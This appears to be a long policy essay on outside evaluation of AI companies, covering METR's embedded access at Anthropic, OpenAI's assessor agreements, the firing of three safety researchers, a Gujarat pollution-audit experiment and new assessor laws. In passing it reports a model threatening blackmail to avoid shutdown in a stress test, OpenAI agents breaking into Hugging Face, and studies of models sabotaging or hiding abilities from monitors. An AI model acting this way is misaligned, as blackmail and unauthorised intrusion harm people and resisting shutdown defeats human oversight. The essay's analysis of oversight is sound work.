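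An Anthropic experiment from that May shows the difficulty. Researchers gave each model access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the team had removed the model's other options one at a time until the harmful choice looked best. The model could still have accepted the shutdown, so the experiment shows what it can do under pressure. It doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, although many headlines suggested it did.

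A control condition would help separate the explanations. For example, researchers could run the same scenario without the threat of shutdown and see whether the model still used the affair against the user. If it did, a wish to avoid shutdown couldn't be the whole explanation.

The criticised researchers had some good replies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that critics were lumping careful studies in with careless ones, and the British paper had itself credited his 2024 experiment with a strong control condition. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that his team had stated prominently that the blackmail scenario was a stress test. His co-author Sören Mindermann accepted that researchers need better training in experimental design, but argued that AI changes so quickly that they also need faster, less rigorous work.

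This criticism deserves extra weight because the institute had reasons not to publish it. The institute's funding depends partly on concern about dangerous AI, and Anthropic, whose work was among the targets, supplies the institute with models. The paper did please some powerful people, including David Sacks, who cited it as proof that such tests were designed to grab headlines. But the institute's researchers wrote that they wanted more rigorous methods because they took the risks seriously.

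The problem extends beyond scheming. Harry Mayne of Oxford University and researchers at the institute and elsewhere reviewed 445 AI evaluations across many subjects. They found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring, used weak scoring methods and claimed more than their evidence supported.

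## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Government institutes and private evaluators mostly test models, but some of the claims that officials most need to check are about what happens inside companies. When Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster", the best evidence for or against his claim was in training records, scores for unreleased models and the experience of researchers. In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with some of the access its employees have.

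### What the companies promised

Amodei made his promise on 12 September, in the essay that called for a slower pace, and he named METR as a suitable evaluator. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

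These phrases are vague, since an engineer and an accountant are both employees but see very different things. OpenAI also said that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. That is sensible planning, but it gives the company a chance to keep an awkward subject out of the assessment.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to pin the promises down. They signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

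1. No AI company owns or governs the evaluator or does other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings. The evaluator discloses its conflicts of interest and keeps full editorial control.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and has limited time to do it.
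4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to change society slowly. An official can therefore support the conditions without deciding who is right about the pace of AI. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, in a personal capacity. They had an interest in good conditions because their organisations might have to work under them, but most of the conditions would help readers too.

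The third condition has a gap that matters for claims about pace. A company could meet all five conditions and still withhold the most useful evidence on how it speeds up its research, because that evidence is likely to be its most valuable intellectual property.

### What outsiders had already done inside

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR judged the company's argument about risk as well as the model. In the first review, a 2025 pilot, METR noted that Anthropic had published much of the evidence it cited, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards. METR also warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

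In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people relying on it. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria. This gave readers an outside opinion on whether Anthropic was right to remove passages they couldn't see. METR also tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

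The most relevant precedent for the pace of AI is METR's (2026) May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of the staff survey behind that conclusion, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access three months later, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access.

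OpenAI's first arrangement of this kind was more improvised. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. That is at most 18 working days between the three of them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

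OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the resulting report and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which retold a Reuters story. The researchers said their main findings remained, which is reassuring, but an official who reads only a summary depends heavily on tone and emphasis.

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, on stricter publication terms. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had made redactions, although they expected more transparency in future, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

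Readers can judge published reports much better when evaluators have the right to disclose redactions. Suppose outsiders write ten reports, five of which contain a damaging finding, and the companies remove the finding from three of those five. Readers then see eight reports with no damaging finding, three of which originally had one. If the evaluators can disclose the redactions, readers know which three to distrust.

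But companies also remove harmless trade secrets. If they did so in three of the five clean reports, six reports would carry a redaction notice, and only three of them would have had damaging material removed. Evaluators therefore need to be able to say both that material is missing and whether it affects their conclusions.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On 1 October, while the companies were still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Press reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on AI safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

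The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was part of that job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during their inquiry. Balesni wrote that someone at OpenAI had told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

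In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

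Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders were mainly judging OpenAI's past record. The two accounts may also both be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can easily share more than the rules allow, particularly if the rules are vague.

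Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The effect on the remaining staff could last longer. Evaluators often learn from casual conversations which records to ask for, and employees who have just seen colleagues dismissed will probably be more careful in those conversations, whichever account of the dismissals is true.

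### Anthropic's agreement with METR

As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Both sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. To prevent this, the companies and evaluators were discussing having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If evaluators accepted such a ban, no individual could examine both companies at once and compare their claims by the same standard.

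Each company disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. According to one of the sources, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

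On 14 October, METR announced the terms it wanted, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic published its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

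Evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the basic design of the AI system). The first two have little to do with capability, but the third may matter more. A better architecture can improve a model without any help from AI, so an evaluator who can't see it may give AI too much credit for the improvement.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

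- At the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.
- At the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator there.

SecureBio is at the first level, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's policy is that companies can't hide poor performance, but it needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything from this review. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Starting with narrow access is a reasonable way to build trust, but it also means that the company decides whether to give a reviewer more access after reading its review. Anthropic requires its evaluators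 to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, but an evaluator who hopes for more access still has a reason to soften its criticism.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, the same week California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access.

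Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will later assess the company's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

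Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. But The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests that its owners value their independence.

The table compares the main terms of METR's and Apollo's agreements. It includes METR's study of the pace of AI research at Anthropic, which the companies negotiated separately from the embedding agreement.

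| | METR at Anthropic, study of pace | METR at Anthropic, embedded | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | unclear | six | six | unclear |
| Duration | 11 weeks, August to October | began in October, end unclear | four months | unclear |
| Access | data on research, computing power and unreleased models | similar to Anthropic's risk teams | selected models, training data and monitoring systems | one training run and its monitoring records |
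| Interviews | about 15, on topics agreed in advance | staff may share nearly everything | OpenAI approves a list of staff | unclear |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors | unclear | METR's donors |
| What the company can remove | any non-public information | narrow categories | confidential information, including evidence | unclear |
| Can the evaluator disclose a removal? | yes | yes, and dispute it | yes, and explain its effect | unclear |

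To publish what OpenAI's employees tell it, Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI that the information is correct or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. If the logs are outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declines, readers learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, as the engineer may have misunderstood why the monitor was off. But asking for confirmation also shows OpenAI what someone said, and if few people knew the fact, the company might guess who it was. After the dismissals, an engineer could reasonably decide not to tell Apollo.

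If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to interview people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

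The missing Slack access would matter a great deal for a claim about AI R&D automation, because an assessor could not check figures based on Slack messages. Anthropic built its index of AI-led research partly from such messages, and OpenAI counted posts in an internal help channel as a sign that researchers were turning to agents.

### Which agreements cover the pace of AI

Nobody has asked the assessors under OpenAI's four agreements to check whether the company has an automated research intern or is on course for an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on safeguards and on alignment, which means whether models do what their developers intend. The assessors may learn in passing how capable the newest models are, but officials still have only OpenAI's own measurements for its claims about automated research.

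Anthropic's agreements with other evaluators also concern safety. SecureBio reviews chemical and biological weapons risks, and Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is discussing work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. METR's embedded team could examine AI R&D automation, because Anthropic's risk reports have covered it and METR has access similar to that of the teams that assess risk. But the team's remit is risks, incidents and practices in general, so METR would have to choose to study automation.

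METR has already studied the question under an arrangement that predates Amodei's pledge. Its assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and led to the November estimate that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work began well before the embedding agreement and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

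Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for, including records of computing power, staff numbers, the efficiency of training methods and the code its researchers wrote. It refused a few requests because the information was too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis, according to the newsletter thezvi. METR thought they knew the subject best. They probably made the study more accurate, but they worked for the company it was about.

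METR drew several conclusions beyond the benchmark estimate:

- It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.
- It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae.
- It saw no convincing evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the study and it was not confident.

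These findings broadly support Amodei's claim that progress had become much faster mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, but less precisely than the headline suggests. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it would add about a quarter of the old pace in the first case (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) and 1.6 times the old pace in the second (0.8 × 2). Progress would be faster in both cases, but only the second would clearly be "drastically" faster.

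Amodei also dated the change to about the summer of 2026, whereas METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period before it. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so its average for the whole year can't show whether there was a new jump in the summer. A study of Anthropic also can't show whether recursive self-improvement is starting "across the industry", as Amodei wrote.

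The study gave METR weaker publication rights than the embedding agreement that followed, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and identify which findings depended on that evidence. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

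McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is plausible, since rivals would certainly read an explanation of what speeds up Anthropic's research. But a company that cared only about its trade secrets would say the same thing, so readers can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from the argument.

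The risk of giving others a roadmap is a reason not to publish the full report, but it doesn't apply if officials read it confidentially. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report and whatever else it knows. Officials could then judge whether the missing evidence supports the 80% estimate. Until then, they should trust the benchmark estimate more, because it depends less on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

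Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its finding that the company is improving its models twice as fast, which investors may welcome. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes the result more convincing, because if the team had predicted it, donors' or staff members' expectations of fast progress would have been a simpler explanation.

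METR also needed inside access, including to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, to find that the report understated the acceleration, because testing a released model could not have shown this.

### Small teams and company consent

Critics of the agreements worry mainly that they involve too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and warned that auditors in large organisations find real problems in the areas they reach but leave the rest unexamined. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

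The new teams are still much larger than their predecessors. Six people from Apollo working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. They also have only four claims to assess. Six people would probably be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic's AI-led research index holds up on a random sample. Krell's objection applies more strongly to any general conclusion that a company is safe.

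The other main criticism is that the evaluations depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and set the terms. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. Mowshowitz still welcomed OpenAI's agreements as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but insisted that they did not meet Altman's pledge.

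Defenders of the arrangements can point out that almost nobody else outside the companies sees this evidence. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Global Security Mag that this was the kind of oversight people had been asking for, and that companies rarely offer it voluntarily. Without METR's access, officials would have had to rely on Anthropic's word or on guesses from its public models.

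Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, since bank examiners also sit among the staff, read internal records and keep much of what they learn confidential. Krell argued that the comparison also counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades.

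A bigger difference is who sends them. Bank examiners work for an agency that the law empowers to inspect the bank, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't replace them. They can keep their evidence secret from the public, but the agency still reads it and can order the bank to change. METR has no such agency behind it. It can tell the public that Anthropic removed something, but it can't take the removed material to an official who has the power to act on it.

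## Changing who pays the assessor: an experiment with pollution auditors and the new AI laws

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators got inside access. Companies in many other industries also choose their own assessors, and usually pay them too. Researchers have measured how this affects the results, and in the Indian state of Gujarat they also tested an alternative.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

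Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have needed a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The factory used to choose the auditor and pay the fee. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for a false report. Auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

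Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new scheme and left the rest under the old rules. The scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised.
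- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new scheme cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

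Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the factories in the scheme.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at those outside it. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

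The scheme's effect on pollution is less certain than its effect on false reports. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories outside the scheme, and capping the most extreme readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues believed those readings were real because the same factories had a history of violations.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the scheme got it at the same time, so there was no random comparison. Two years may be too short to learn whether the people doing the re-checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

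In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose who audits whom. Factories now pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Duflo and her co-authors belong to J-PAL, a research network, so it has an interest in presenting the reform as a success. J-PAL credits the experiment with a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, although the original paper found no significant change in air pollution. It also doesn't report whether false readings fell after the state adopted the system.

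### Industry-funded drug trials

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for longer than anyone has studied AI evaluators. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies. It combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a drug or device worked well. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

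Lundh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference with the standard checks for bias, such as whether a trial assigned its patients at random. A sponsor can influence the result in ways these checks miss, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. A carefully run AI test could similarly mislead officials if the company picked the benchmark or decided which scores to release.

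Sponsored studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results. The ratio was 0.83, but it comes from only six papers, and its confidence interval (0.70 to 0.98) ends just below 1, which would mean no difference. Officials who read only the summary of an assessment could miss a mismatch of this kind.

Mixed funding may reduce the effect without removing it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders.

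This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because the sponsors weren't assigned at random. Companies may drop weak drugs early and pay for trials only of the promising ones, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Research on credit ratings gives more direct evidence that who pays affects the assessment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

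### What AI could copy from Gujarat

Governments could easily copy the fixed fee. An evaluator that is paid the same amount whatever it finds, from a fund the company doesn't control, has less reason to please the company. Random assignment would be harder, because only a handful of private groups specialise in testing the most capable AI models, whereas the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. A company could guess which group it would get, and some groups would have to step aside because of conflicts of interest.

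Re-checking a random fifth of the work would also achieve little. If six companies each had two assessments a year, a government would re-check only two or three assessments a year, too few to learn which assessors are biased. It would have to re-check most of them, which would be feasible because there would be so few.

The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI assessments is in what the assessor measures. Two competent people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. An AI model's score also depends on the tester's skill. METR, for example, got much better results from one OpenAI model with its own scaffold than with OpenAI's. If a second tester gets a lower score, that tester may just be less skilled. A higher score is more informative, because it usually means that the first tester missed something.

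Paying AI evaluators to agree with a re-check could therefore backfire, because they would learn to use the same methods as the checkers and would all miss the same abilities.

Governments could still re-check part of an AI test, much as they would re-check a factory's emissions. A second assessor could confirm which version of the model the first one tested, re-score a random sample of its recorded attempts, and repeat some runs with the same scaffold. This is easier in one respect than in Gujarat, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day but a company can keep an exact copy of a model. These checks would catch a false report but not poor testing by an honest assessor.

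Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that might measure assessors' skill. An employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it notices. Similarly, a government could give AI evaluators a model deliberately trained to hide an ability, and count how often they found it. It could use a freely downloadable model, so no company would have to cooperate. The hidden ability might be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but the government would know the right answer.

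Re-checks would also have to look for errors in both directions, because an AI company may want a high score for mathematics and a low one for hacking. The factories in Gujarat all wanted low pollution readings.

### What the new laws require

Several American states have passed laws on AI assessors, and Congress is considering others. Many of these laws and bills use the term independent verification organization, meaning a body that a state recognises as qualified and independent enough to assess AI systems. For the American laws, the table relies mainly on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and colleagues.

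| Measure | Status | Must companies have an assessment? | What assessors must show | Ties it could weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | law, September 2026 | no, it recognises assessors | "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | money and people, if the state is strict |
| California AB 1405 | law, September 2026 | no, it registers AI auditors | registration by 2029 | none through registration alone |
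| Connecticut HB 5222 | law, May 2026 | no, a voluntary pilot | state approval, for up to five groups | control of the test |
| Illinois SB 315 | law, July 2026 | yes, every year from 2028 | "competent" and "financially independent" | money, and access in part |
| FRONTIER AI Act | bill in Congress, July 2026 | yes, every six months | a licence through the Commerce Department | control of the test, and access in part |
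| EU code of practice | voluntary to sign | yes for signatories, with exceptions | qualified, independent and external | access in part |
| White House accord | voluntary | a pledge that nobody can enforce | an outside auditor | none reliably |

California's SB 813 lets organisations apply to a state agency for recognition as independent assessors. Recognition will help a company or an official choose an assessor, but developers don't have to hire one. If companies don't want to be assessed, well-qualified assessors could end up without work.

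Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for assessment, because a company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" if someone sues it. The state sets the risk standards, so the company can't choose an easy test. But the legal benefit makes a pass more valuable, which puts more pressure on any assessor that wants repeat business to give one. Randomly assigning assessors to companies would help most in a scheme like this one.

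The Illinois law is the only enacted state law in the table that requires companies to have an assessment. It covers large developers of advanced AI and the catastrophic risks their models could create. Its effect depends largely on how the state interprets "financially independent". In ordinary accounting, an auditor paid by its client can count as independent if it holds no shares in the client and doesn't sell it certain other services. If Illinois reads the phrase the same way, companies could still choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. If the phrase means that auditors can't take the company's money at all, somebody else will have to pay, and the law as Kalkar and colleagues describe it doesn't specify who.

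The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. The department's own testing centre, which is short of money and under political pressure, would also develop testing frameworks. This would give companies less control of the tests and the government more. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would let the centre license assessors and protect them from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That would stop a company from suing over an unflattering report but also remove one of the penalties for careless work. The draft would also override some state AI laws, though possibly not the ones in the table.

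Ohio is considering a licence for assessors that the state could revoke if they lost their independence. Such a rule would have covered Scale AI after Meta bought nearly half of it.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Companies appoint these evaluators themselves. A company can skip the outside testing if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

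The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would face no legal penalty. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this kind of self-regulation "risks cheapening" independent assessment.

None of the quoted requirements covers publication. An assessor could meet every one of them and still work under a contract that let the company remove damaging passages from the report. A company that is legally required to have an assessment can't refuse to let assessors in, but it could still limit what they see. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes over access to an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides, and letting assessors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Companies would then gain less from withholding information.

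The laws also do little to help officials check claims about the pace of AI. The Illinois law and the federal bill both focus on catastrophic risks. An auditor might examine AI R&D automation as one source of such risks, but nobody would have to report whether progress had become "drastically faster". Illinois also won't require audits until 2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March of that year.

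In Gujarat, the factories with the most to fear from the regulator made nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that penalties matter as much as audits. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only after an evaluation found that "imminent catastrophic risk is posed", such as a risk of killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. With a threshold that high, a company could receive many bad reports before any of them had legal consequences. A lower threshold would give companies more reason to fix problems early, but also to fight every finding.

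### Paying from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a scheme for AI similar to the one in Gujarat. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. An administrator, separate from the companies and the assessors, would choose an assessor for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings. A company could object to an assessor because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could block this.

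The administrator would first ask for bids and rule out any group without the necessary skills or security, then rotate the work among the rest or let them compete. This suits AI better than random assignment, since a specialist in biology shouldn't be testing a model's hacking ability. But it gives the administrator discretion that Gujarat's software was designed to remove, and an administrator who often deals with the same companies may come to prefer assessors who cause less trouble.

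Existing schemes show how parts of this could work:

- American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the government's review of their products. They can't choose a different reviewer.
- Britain's financial regulator can order an expert review of a firm and make the firm pay for it.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the American government and car makers. Separate committees select and review its research.

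American accounting is only a partial precedent. Since 2002, public companies have paid for a board that inspects their auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues didn't know of any market where the audited party had no direct role in hiring its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that would set standards with government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Their proposal would be easier to adopt because companies would keep paying auditors directly for now. But auditors in Gujarat already faced certification, time limits and the threat of losing their licences, and they still invented readings.

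Governments could instead pay for assessments out of taxes, which would remove company money. Kalkar and colleagues object that the companies should pay because they profit from the products and create the risks. They also warn that a government body can suffer from political changes, budget cuts and limits on pay. They would accept some public money alongside the companies' fees, as at the Health Effects Institute. Public funding would make most sense for work that no single company should pay for, such as developing new tests or training evaluators.

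### Cost, people and capture

The cost is probably manageable. If six companies each had two assessments a year, and each assessment took six people four months, like Apollo's work at OpenAI, the total would be 24 person-years of work annually. At an illustrative $500,000 per person-year, that would cost $12 million plus computing. Donors have recently pledged several times as much to METR alone. A fee of this size would matter little to the largest companies but could burden a small one, which is why Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale.

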